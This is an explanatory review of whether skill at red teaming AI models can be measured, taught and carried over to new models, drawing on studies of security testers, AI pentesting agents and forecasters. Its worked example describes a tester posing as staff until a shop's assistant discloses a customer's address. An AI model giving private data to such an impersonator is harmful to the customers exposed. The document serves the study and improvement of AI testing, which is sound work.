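# Skill at finding failures in AI models: what it consists of, whether it can be taught, and whether it carries over to new models

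## What the skill is and how one could test for it

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or behave unsafely so that its developer can fix the problem. The name comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" faced enemy "red teams". It reached AI through computer security, where a red team tries to break into a network as a real intruder would. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 (CSET, 2025). Participants generally agreed that red teaming involves playing the adversary. They also acknowledged that it had no best practices, and it was unclear what should count as a model's failure.

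Most red teamers work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which developers train to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training forbids, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests. Many models now act as agents that read email and web pages on a user's behalf. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material to divert the agent from its task. Elicitation is a broader term for getting a model to show a behaviour or ability that it does not show by default. It includes work that involves no attack, such as coaxing a model into its best performance on a chemistry exam, though people often use the term interchangeably with red teaming.

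### One working session

Suppose an online shop runs a language-model assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders. The shop hires a red teamer, Ines, and its engineers add a made-up customer and address to the database. The target behaviour Ines chooses is disclosing that address to someone with no right to it. She asks for it outright and the assistant refuses. She reads the refusal closely and notices a remark that staff may see addresses, so she poses as an employee. The reply now contains a street but no house number. She keeps the pose, changes her reason for asking, and gets a full address on the ninth attempt.

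Ines still has to judge whether the result counts as a failure. Language models sometimes make up plausible details, so she compares the address with the database. The same input can also produce different replies, so she sends the message ten more times and gets the address in three of the replies.

CSET describes much the same procedure, in which testers are told what the model is not supposed to do and then prompt it repeatedly with different strategies. In automated red teaming, a program, usually another AI model, writes and refines the attacks. People could differ in skill at any step of the loop. For example, someone with many ideas but poor judgement of results would report many false alarms.

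Comparisons of red teamers should also account for how success is measured and how many attempts each tester makes. The attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt works, and the two can differ widely. A tester who makes 200 attempts on 20 forbidden requests, and succeeds once on each of ten requests, has succeeded in 5% of attempts and 50% of test cases. A tester can also appear more skilled just by making more attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, a tester who stops after 10 attempts has an 18% chance of finding something, while an equally skilled one who makes 50 has a 64% chance.

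Luck can also distort the ranking. If 500 equally able testers each make those 50 attempts and average one success, one or two of them will probably have five or more and top the ranking by chance.

### Who counts as an expert

Experience and reputation are unreliable signs of expertise, though people are usually called experts because of them. Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, collected cases in which researchers measured experienced people's performance and found it unexceptional. Experienced programmers did not always outperform computer science students on programming tasks. Wine experts who could not see the label did only slightly better than regular wine drinkers. General physicians diagnosed heart sounds and X-rays less accurately the longer they had been out of training.

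Ericsson, a psychologist, looked for reproducibly superior performance on tasks that capture the essence of the work. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* likewise includes superior, reproducible performance in its definition of expertise. In chess, researchers show players of different strength the same positions, taken from unpublished games between masters, and ask each player for the best move. An equivalent test for red teamers would give everybody the same model version, the same forbidden behaviours and the same number of hours, with judges who do not know whose attack they are scoring. The organisers would then repeat the test with fresh targets to find out whether the winner had merely been lucky.

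Not every trade can meet this standard. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, note that researchers who study professionals in the field, such as fire commanders, mostly rely on colleagues' opinions of who is good. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* describes a test that Weiss and Shanteau proposed for work whose outcomes are not well defined, which is whether a person treats similar problems alike and different problems differently. This test is weaker because a person can be consistently wrong. Red teaming falls somewhere in between, because a tester can check in a database whether an address is real but has no such record for checking whether a reply was harmful.

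### What practice explains

Ericsson attributed superior performance to deliberate practice, which is much more specific than spending many hours practicing. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) gives four criteria: a qualified teacher trains the person individually, the trainee can form a mental picture of the goal, the exercise gives immediate feedback, and the trainee makes repeated, revised attempts. The idea goes back to a 1993 study of violinists, in which the best had practiced for more than 10,000 hours on average by age 20, compared with about 7,800 for good players and 4,600 for the least accomplished group.

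*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) tested the idea more broadly by pooling 88 studies with 11,135 participants to estimate how much of the variance in performance, roughly the spread between better and worse performers, accumulated practice could explain. In the corrected figures, practice explained 24% of the variance in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions, or 14% overall (*Corrigendum*, 2018; values given in Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020, *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*).

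The 1% figure is weaker evidence against training professional red teamers than it looks, because it rests on just seven effect sizes from 321 people and measures differences between people, not whether practice helps a given person. Hambrick and colleagues stress that training may improve everyone and still leave people with equal training at very different skill levels. Members of one Buenos Aires chess club, for example, reported needing from 3,016 to 23,608 hours to reach master level.

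Ericsson and Harwell objected that the meta-analysis had counted lectures, team training and many other activities that were not deliberate practice. They excluded the studies that failed their criteria and found a correlation of 0.54 in the rest, which corresponds to 29% of the variance. They then adjusted for measurement error by dividing the 29% by the assumed reliability of the practice estimates (0.6) and of the performance measures (0.8), and 0.29 / (0.6 × 0.8) gives about 61%. This result depends heavily on the 0.6. With the 0.8 that Hambrick and colleagues had assumed for practice in an earlier analysis, it would be about 45%. None of the effect sizes they kept came from a profession, so the dispute leaves open how much practice helps in work such as red teaming.

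Ericsson's prescription is also hard to apply. Harwell and Southwick (2021) explain in *Beyond 10,000 Hours* that deliberate practice needs a teacher and a well-developed field with proven training methods. Without those, a learner can still do purposeful practice, which has specific goals, full attention and feedback, or naive practice, which is repetition in the hope of improvement. A red teamer in a trade without agreed best practices probably gets purposeful practice at best.

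### Conditions under which expertise develops

Macnamara et al. also sorted activities by how predictable they are. In their original figures, practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. How much practice matters seems to depend on the kind of task as well as the person.

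*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) had already made this argument. The review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, depending on the task. Shanteau also listed the task features associated with good and poor performance, and red teaming has some of each.

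| Favours expertise | Hinders expertise | Red teaming of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Static material | Changing material | Changes with each release |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | Behaviour, though a machine's |
| Experts agree on what they see | Experts disagree | Disagreement over what counts as a failure |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Mixed, since one input can draw different replies |
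| Tolerance for some errors | Little tolerance for errors | A failed attempt costs little, a missed failure may cost a lot |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | Repetitive within one model |
| Feedback | No feedback | Immediate for an attempt, none for missed failures |
| Objective analysis | Subjective analysis only | Depends on the target behaviour |
| Problem splits into parts | Problem does not split | Splits by target, less easily by cause |
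| Common decision aids | Rare decision aids | Programs can write and score attacks |

Kahneman spent his career showing how intuition fails and Klein studied experts whose intuition works, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse's hunch that an infant is falling ill meets both conditions, but a trader's hunch about a share price doesn't meet the first, because any publicly known cue would already have moved the price.

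Red teaming gives Ines plenty of feedback on the attacks she tries, because she learns within seconds whether each one has worked and can make hundreds in a day. But she never receives a list of the failures she missed. CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. If Ines finds nothing in two days, she can't tell whether the assistant is sound or she has missed a serious weakness. She may therefore learn to judge reliably which lines of attack are promising, but she gets hardly any feedback on her judgment that a model is safe.

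Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for instance, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. They also warn that people's confidence doesn't show where their skill ends. One way to test skill without relying on confidence is an auditing game, an experiment in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is, so that the organisers can count the misses.

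Regularity is the harder condition to assess. People can develop skill even when a model's replies vary, just as they can in poker despite chance. The difficulty comes with each new model generation, meaning a developer's next major release, because the developer trains it anew and usually hardens it against known attacks. A red teamer who reports a weakness therefore helps to remove it. This puts Ines in something like the position of the trader, whose cues lose value once others know them, although how much value her cues lose would have to be measured.

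### Three kinds of transfer

Psychologists use the term transfer for cases where learning one task improves performance on another. Near transfer is between tasks that closely resemble each other, such as driving two makes of car. Far transfer is between tasks that are similar only in an abstract way, such as chess and business strategy. Near transfer is common, but far transfer has been much harder to demonstrate.

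Practice can fail to carry over even to a fairly similar task. Ericsson and Harwell cite a study of sixteen musicians that measured skill at sight-reading, which means playing an unfamiliar piece without rehearsal. Hours of deliberate practice did not correlate significantly with this skill (0.32), but hours spent accompanying other performers did (0.63). With so small a sample, the difference between the two correlations may be partly due to chance. Still, the result fits the pattern of fractionated expertise, in which people get better at the specific tasks they practise.

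The question "Does it still work on the new model?" can mean three different things to red teamers. Suppose the shop replaces its assistant with one from the next model generation and invites Ines back.

She first sends her old message, word for word, and receives the address. This is attack transfer, in which an attack text that worked on one model also works on another. We learn nothing about Ines from this, because anyone with a copy of the message could have done the same.

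Now suppose the old message fails, but posing as a colleague works again once Ines rewrites the request. This is technique transfer, in which a general kind of attack keeps working on other models once someone rewords it. A novice might have managed it too if Ines had explained the idea.

Finally, suppose posing as a colleague fails however Ines words it. She studies the new assistant's replies, notices that it is careless when summarising documents, and uses this to get the address sooner than other testers given the same time. If she can do this repeatedly, she shows skill transfer, which means that a person or system good at finding failures in one model is also good at finding them in another, perhaps by other means.

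A researcher can measure attack transfer by replaying saved texts, and technique transfer by having somebody reword them. To measure skill transfer, the same people must attack both models, and each person's results must be compared with those of other testers. If Ines's success rate per attempt falls from 30% to 5% while everybody else's falls from 10% to 1%, the new model is harder to attack, but she is still the best tester. She may be ahead only because she knows more techniques. Giving novices her full list and seeing how much of the gap remains would help to separate skill from knowledge of techniques.

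### Four questions

Four questions apply to anybody who hunts for hidden faults, whether in software, in intelligence reports or in AI models.

1. **Do people differ reliably?** The same people have to come out ahead more than once, on comparable tasks and with comparable effort. A single ranking is not enough.

2. **What explains the difference?** Talent is one candidate, but so are hours worked, better tools, knowledge of known techniques and plain persistence.

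3. **Can it be taught?** Much skill is tacit knowledge, know-how that its holder uses but cannot fully put into words. This need not be the end of the matter. Kahneman and Klein recount how nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, yet could not at first describe how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and drew out a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature, which then went into a training programme for new nurses. To codify a skill is to put it into a form that others can use without its holder, such as a manual, checklist, course, dataset or program. The real test is whether newcomers who receive it find more failures than newcomers who do not.

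4. **Does it carry over to new models?** In the older trades, the counterpart is a new program or a new subject. The strongest evidence would be the same people leading again after their old techniques have stopped working.

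## People who find security holes in software

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner never meant to allow, such as reading other customers' data. Software testers and white-hat hackers both look for vulnerabilities for a living. Testers usually work for the company that makes the program and check it before release. White-hat hackers attack it after release with the company's permission, often for a bounty on each new flaw. This work is well suited to studying skill because others can usually confirm a reported vulnerability by running the program.

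### Same steps, different experience

For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka, Stevens and colleagues interviewed 25 white-hat hackers and software testers about how they work. Both groups described the same six steps. They gather information about the program, including its known flaws, and then learn how it operates. Next they map its attack surface, which is every place where an outsider can give it input. They send unusual inputs to those places, by hand or with tools, and watch what happens. If the program misbehaves, they judge whether an attacker could exploit it. Finally, they write a report that helps the developers fix the flaw.

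Both groups follow these steps, and Votipka and colleagues traced the difference between them mainly to the variety of vulnerabilities that people had seen before. Variety helps most with exploring and recognising, because someone who has seen a kind of flaw knows where to look for the next one and what it looks like. People without this background "relied on stumbling across vulnerabilities incidentally", which took a long time and gave uneven results.

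Hackers learned about many kinds of flaw by working on many systems, practising on contest puzzles with planted flaws, reading other people's vulnerability reports and discussing their work with other hackers. A tester who spends years on one company's product mostly sees the kinds of flaw that product tends to have.

Interviews show how people explain their own success, and those explanations are often wrong. Votipka and colleagues did not measure how many vulnerabilities each person could find. Hackers also choose their own targets and often earn money for each find, which may account for part of the gap.

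### Years of work and variety of exposure

If variety matters most, a long career should help only when it exposes a person to new kinds of flaw. Several studies of code review, in which developers read each other's code for mistakes, fit this idea. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013), 30 developers reviewed a web application with seven known flaws. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers did not reliably do better.

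Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, found that code reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a security flaw. They compared 516 reviews in which a reviewer caught a flaw with 374 in which the reviewers let one through. The reviews came from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system whose developers review every change before accepting it.

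Each review a reviewer had already done multiplied their odds of catching the flaw (the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it) by 0.99. This small effect could add up, because some reviewers had done several hundred reviews. If every review had the same effect, a hundred more would multiply the odds by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Because the published figure is rounded, the result could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.61.

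Paul and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers get tired, hurry, or learn little about security from ordinary reviews. The last explanation fits the data well. The researchers searched 404,878 reviews to find the 516 catches, about one in 785. Their keyword search probably missed some, but a developer could still do a hundred reviews without catching a security flaw. This would explain why experience did not help, but not why it seemed to hurt. Fatigue could better explain that, and the most experienced reviewers may also get the hardest changes.

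Reviewers were, however, more likely to catch a flaw in a file if they had taken part in a larger share of that file's earlier reviews (odds ratio 1.83). The kind of flaw mattered too. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions that programmers know to be dangerous, which they could spot from a line or two, but missed 72 of 81 failures to check users' input, which are hard to see without running the code.

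These are correlations from one project, but *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment. The researchers asked 150 participants, most of them software engineers, to review the same 160 lines of code online, in which they had planted two vulnerabilities. The program copied users' personal details into a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with a method that experts have long considered weak.

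The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. They gave one group no special instructions and asked the other three to look for security flaws. Two of those three also received a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items that all applied to the code.

| Group | Participants | Found the leak into the log | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
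| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Request to look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Request and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Request and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Participants without instructions found 12% of the flaws and the rest found 54%, or about four and a half times as many. Braz and colleagues write that the request made participants eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but eight is the ratio of the odds, not of the percentages. The effect is still very large for one sentence of advice. A low score in a code review may therefore reflect what reviewers were paying attention to as much as what they were able to find.

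Adding checklists to the request brought no detectable improvement, although they covered both flaws. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the published estimates are compatible with anything from halving the odds of finding a flaw to tripling them. The participants' comments suggest that the benefit might be small because people told where to look must still be able to recognize a flaw. Several who missed the weak password protection blamed a lack of knowledge, and one had considered the method and judged it a good choice.

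Years of professional experience made no significant difference either. Having come across the specific mistake before seems to have mattered more. Only one of the 33 participants without instructions noticed the leak into the log, and this person worked at a bank that sent its staff emails warning about this mistake. A participant outside this group noticed it because a previous job had involved preventing such leaks.

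Years of experience and the variety of flaws a reviewer has seen therefore seem to be separate variables. A reviewer can work for years without seeing a new kind of flaw, or learn about one from a single email. The evidence that variety matters is still indirect, because none of these studies counted the kinds of flaw each participant had seen before. A direct test would count them, give everyone the same code, and check whether variety predicts success among people with equally long careers. It would also have to control for familiarity with the code, which seems to have helped the Chromium OS reviewers but would help them little on a new program.

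### What predicted success at breaking other teams' code

Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) had more participants and a stricter measure of success in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*. They ran three contests in 2015 and 2016 in which teams spent about two weeks writing a program to a given specification. One of the tasks was a simulated bank and cash machine that had to withstand an attacker who could intercept messages between the two. The teams then had about two weeks to attack each other's programs. They could read the source code, and they had to prove every flaw with a test that the organisers' software could check.

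The attacks involved 141 teams. Many of their members had just finished a series of online courses in cybersecurity, and on average they had been programming for more than nine years. Parker and colleagues then looked for characteristics that correlated with finding more security flaws.

Teams found 1.2 more security flaws for each additional member (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 2.04). Teams that had also built a program good enough to qualify found 4.0 more than teams that had not (0.13 to 7.92), though this difference could be very large or close to zero. Team size, having a qualifying program and the choice of contest together explained 20% of the variance, so most of the difference between teams had other causes.

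The effect of team size shows how much effort matters, since a larger team can read more code. The effect of having built a system is harder to interpret. Parker and colleagues think that people who have built one understand better how similar systems fail. But of the 141 teams, 18 had tried to build a system and failed to qualify, and only eight had not tried. The comparison is therefore largely between teams that could write a working program and teams that could not, and general programming ability may explain much of the effect.

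The best statistical model for security flaws left out years of programming experience, but the model for total attack score, which also counted ordinary bugs, included it. In that model, each additional year of experience was associated with 88 more points (interval −2 to 177), compared with 387 for each additional team member. Experience may have helped a little, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

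About a quarter of the teams used software that analyses code or generates test inputs automatically, and they did no measurably better than teams that read the code and tested it by hand. Parker and colleagues point out that these tools mostly catch generic errors such as crashes, whereas the flaws in their contests usually came from faulty design or misuse of encryption. A tool's value evidently depends on the kind of flaw, which matters for any attempt to replace skill with automation.

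### Dividing the work between novices and masters

*The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, 2020) is the best test of whether this trade can be codified, and it relies heavily on one such tool. The researchers worked for the US armed forces and the National Security Agency. They wanted to turn the search for vulnerabilities into an assembly line, so that a team with few experts could make good use of its beginners.

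Their main tool was fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs until one makes it crash. A fuzzer can run unattended for days, but someone usually has to write a harness first, which is code that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the right part of the program. Writing harnesses takes much of the human effort, and it is much harder for some programs than others.

Nosco and colleagues distinguish three levels of skill by what a person can do when a tool doesn't work. An apprentice can run existing tools on a program but has little experience modifying software. A journeyman can alter the program until the tools work on it. A master can alter the tools or build new ones. This definition is much easier to apply than years of service, because a team leader can see where somebody gets stuck.

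The process follows the six steps of Votipka and colleagues, with one more at the beginning for choosing a target. To guide the choice, Nosco and colleagues offer a simple formula for the expected profit of an investigation:

P = (L × V) − (T × S)

Here L is the likelihood of success, V its value, T the time required and S the level of skill required. The terms have no common unit, so a team can use the formula to guide its thinking but can't calculate a result. The formula implies that an easy program can be a better target than an important one, especially for a beginner.

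Most teams instead use what Nosco and colleagues call depth-first search, in which a team picks one or two important programs and stays with them. Apprentices soon run out of tasks they can manage, while masters may sit idle at the start or do chores that a beginner could have done. Experts do get results this way. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, found 26 bugs in the Safari browser over a year with tools it had built.

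In breadth-first search, the team starts with a long queue of programs. An apprentice tries the simplest thing on each one, stops as soon as the work becomes difficult, writes down what happened and passes the program on to the journeymen. Masters take on only programs that are exceptionally important or on which everyone else has failed despite signs of bugs. They work from the notes everyone else has made.

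Nosco and colleagues compared the two strategies in November 2019 with twelve volunteers from US Cyber Command. More than half of the original 15 applicants had less than a year of hacking experience. After a day of introductions and training, the volunteers formed two balanced teams of six. Team A spent four working days on depth-first search while Team B used breadth-first search, and then the teams swapped strategies for another four days.

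All the targets came from an old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers. The depth-first teams had two programs to attack and the breadth-first teams had about a thousand. Fuzzing involves chance, so the researchers afterwards ran every harness through three separate 24-hour rounds and counted the distinct bugs in each.

| Team and week | Strategy | Harnesses | Distinct bugs in each fuzzing round |
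|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, week 1 | Depth-first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, week 2 | Breadth-first | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, week 1 | Breadth-first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team B, week 2 | Depth-first | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

Across both teams, breadth-first search produced 103 harnesses and an average of 75 bugs per round, while depth-first search produced 20 harnesses and an average of fewer than seven bugs. The swap makes it unlikely that practice or a difference in skill between the teams explains the result, since Team B did far worse in its second week than in its first. Breadth-first search also found more serious bugs, including several that could let an attacker overwrite a program's memory, a type that depth-first search did not find.

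Nosco and colleagues set a strict p-value threshold of 0.020. The comparisons within each team and between the teams in the first week all missed it, with values of 0.032 to 0.038, and only the pooled comparison met it, at 0.002. The misses are weak evidence about the size of the effect, because with three fuzzing rounds on each side, a comparison misses the threshold even when the two sides' results don't overlap at all, as happened here. But repeating the rounds only accounts for chance variation in the fuzzer, not for variation between teams, and there were only two teams.

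One objection is that a thousand programs contain more bugs than two. Nosco and colleagues agree, and say this is why teams should search broadly. That is reasonable for an organisation that wants to find as many bugs as possible, but not for one that has to know whether a particular program is safe. The two depth-first programs were also harder than the average breadth-first one. In addition, the team leaders were investigators on the study, although they say they tried not to favour either strategy.

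Both teams in the experiment had the same training and written process, and differed only in their choice of targets. The results therefore show that people with little experience can find real bugs within days if somebody organises the work around what they can already do. No group of novices worked without the written process, so we don't know how much the rest of it contributed.

The participants also did not demonstrably become more skilled. They took three one-hour tests, one after the training day and one after each strategy, in which they wrote harnesses and looked for bugs in five unfamiliar programs. The differences between the tests just missed the threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.02024), but with only twelve people, this does not rule out improvement. All of them said they had learned something and that breadth-first search was easier for a novice to contribute to.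 But a process can raise a team's output without passing on the masters' skill, and the hardest programs in the queue still had to wait for a master.

### AI agents and human-AI teams

AI agents can now do much of the work that Nosco and colleagues divided among people. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents attack a university network of about 8,000 computers and other devices. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a live system. The researchers asked each professional to work for at least ten hours, paid them $2,000, and scored every confirmed vulnerability for severity and for how technically difficult it was to find and exploit.

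The professionals each found between 3 and 13 valid vulnerabilities, and their scores ranged from 25 to 111. Time spent typing did not correlate with success. The best performers combined automated scans with thorough manual checks, while weaker ones trusted their tools too much. Each person took the test only once, and the winner had scouted the network before the official start, so we can't tell whether the same people would lead again.

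The ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities. Most of them found the same two, but nearly every other vulnerability was found by only one or two people. Even the two most prolific testers, who found 13 each, missed most of the 49. Testers with different experience would be expected to find different vulnerabilities on a large network, but these ten may also just have looked in different places.

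The best agent came second overall. It ran on ARTEMIS, a scaffold that Lin and colleagues built for the study. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, keeps notes, and passes each finding to a separate checker. Several agents used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5, with different scaffolds, so comparing their scores shows how much the organisation of the work matters.

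| Agent | Score | Professionals it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 95.2 | 9 of 10 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 19.4 | 0 of 10 |

With the same model, the best scaffold scored almost three times as much as the worst. Lin and colleagues credit ARTEMIS's better planning and persistence rather than any added knowledge of security. CyAgent, by contrast, stopped after less than two hours and Codex after less than 20 minutes. These are single runs, but they suggest that people can write at least the organisational part of the skill as a program.

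ARTEMIS was weaker at recognizing when to use an attack. Lin and colleagues took four vulnerabilities that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. It found each of the four at least once. They conclude that the agent had the technical ability to carry out these attacks but had trouble spotting the patterns that called for them. Votipka and colleagues had attributed experienced hackers' advantage to a similar skill at recognizing patterns.

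The agents also raised more false alarms. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings, of which 55% were valid, while eight of the ten professionals made no invalid submissions. However, the GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour, compared with $59 for the version that came second and about $60 for a professional. Conditions were somewhat artificial, since the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The agents also ran on models from 2025, so their scores are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

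*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied how people worked with AI in a 24-hour university capture-the-flag contest, where players exploit planted flaws to recover hidden strings of text. All 17 puzzles were new, so nobody could look up the answers. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and got access to an AI assistant.

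The researchers also gave the puzzles to autonomous agents, with up to three attempts at each. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. The same agent scored 1,100 with the weakest of the three available models. The participants had access to the same models through their assistant, and Tang and colleagues attribute much of the participants' difficulty to vague requests and missing context.

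Among participants who knew little about security but had a lot of experience with AI, 64% still reached middling or high scores, and 91% solved more than one puzzle. Of those with neither security knowledge nor AI experience, 85% solved at most one. Of the three participants who knew a fair amount about security but had little experience with AI, two also solved at most one.

These figures are only tentative evidence because the groups were small and participants rated their own knowledge. More importantly, Tang and colleagues measured experience with AI by asking how many security puzzles people had already solved with its help. A newcomer with high AI expertise had therefore solved more than five, and so had already been exposed to vulnerabilities.

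The highest scores went to people who were strong in both. Eight of the ten best individual scorers had attended no more than two earlier contests, and four of them had attended none, but nearly all reported at least intermediate knowledge of the subject. As in the studies of code review, length of experience was a poor predictor of performance. Knowledgeable players contributed ideas about where the flaw might be and details that the assistant could not see. When the assistant took a wrong approach, players who knew little tended to follow it and stick with it.

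Many novices pasted in a whole puzzle and asked for the solution, and when that failed they asked again. Repeated requests of this kind worked 13% of the time, while novices succeeded at 27% of their tasks overall and people with high AI expertise at 62%. One participant with no background in any of the contest's subjects instead kept asking the assistant to explain things. They solved several puzzles and finished second among the complete beginners, and said afterwards that the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

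## Intelligence analysts and forecasters

Intelligence analysts also search for what they cannot see, and the people they study often try to mislead them. A government planning an attack will hide its preparations and may fake signs of peaceful intentions. Analysts get much less feedback than hackers do. An analyst who concludes that a country has no secret weapons programme may not learn the truth for years, if ever, so the work does not meet Kahneman and Klein's feedback condition. A red teamer who finds nothing wrong with a model is in much the same position.

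*Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a set of excerpts from a book by Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, distinguishes secrets from mysteries. Secrets are facts that somebody could discover, such as the location of a missile. Mysteries are questions about future events and leaders' intentions, which a single piece of secret information rarely settles. A weakness in an AI model is a secret in this sense, because the right input would reveal it.

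### The Good Judgment Project

Researchers have had most success measuring skill on mysteries about the future, because the answers eventually become known. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to make the most accurate forecasts of world events. The Good Judgment Project won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years.

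The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. They gave each event a probability and could revise it as often as they liked until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Payment did not depend on accuracy, but leader boards showed who was doing best.

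The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, one takes the probability that the forecaster gave it and subtracts 1 if the outcome occurred or 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of the squared differences, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster says that an event is 90% likely, and therefore 10% likely not to happen:

- If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
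- If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

Somebody who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42, while one who has the same belief but says 100% can expect 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

A score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. In September 2011 the project asked whether a deadly confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started with an estimate of about 20%, roughly how often such events had happened in the past, and lowered it as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this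 question and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, where a higher score is worse, although the trained teams were more accurate overall. Researchers could distinguish skill from luck only because the tournament scored 199 questions over the two years.

### What selection, training, teaming and practice added

The project assigned most forecasters to their groups at random. In the first year, some took about 45 minutes of probability training, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Others took scenario training, which taught them to imagine more possible futures and question their assumptions, much as intelligence agencies already taught their analysts to do. A third group had no training. Some forecasters worked alone, while others joined teams that shared news and reasoning on a website.

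In the second year, the project named the 60 best performers from the first year, roughly the top 2%, superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. The average scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts, were as follows.

| Group | First week of question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
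| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite team (superforecasters) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training cut error by 8% among people working alone, teamwork cut it by 18% among untrained people, and the two together cut it by 28%. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so these averages partly reflect their choices, but training and teamwork still helped when Mellers and colleagues compared scores question by question.

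The tournament ran for two more years. Over all four years, probability training of no more than an hour improved the scores of people working alone by 6% to 12%. The gain was small, but it lasted for most of a year, which is remarkably long after so short a course. In the final year, trained forecasters recorded which principles they had used. Comparing events with similar past ones was associated with greater accuracy, but using the principles from political science was not.

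The effect of practice is harder to assess. Returning forecasters were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, which matches what the code review studies found about years of experience. People who made more forecasts per question did better in the first three years, but they may also have been keener or had more time to read the news.

In the middle two weeks, the superforecasters' error was 32% lower than that of trained ordinary teams. Selection cannot explain the whole difference, because the project also grouped the superforecasters together. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, so they could use newer information. But their lead was already large in the first week, when there had been little news to react to. A cleaner test would have left half of the top performers in their old groups.

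The same problem affects the evidence on whether the best forecasters stayed on top. If luck had put them there, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year. Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report no such fall in either of two consecutive years. But being in an elite team might have improved forecasters enough to hide one. Stronger evidence comes from *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the project's forecasters, most of whom were never in an elite team. Their skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Since the questions changed from year to year, the forecasters differed reliably in something more general than knowledge of particular questions.

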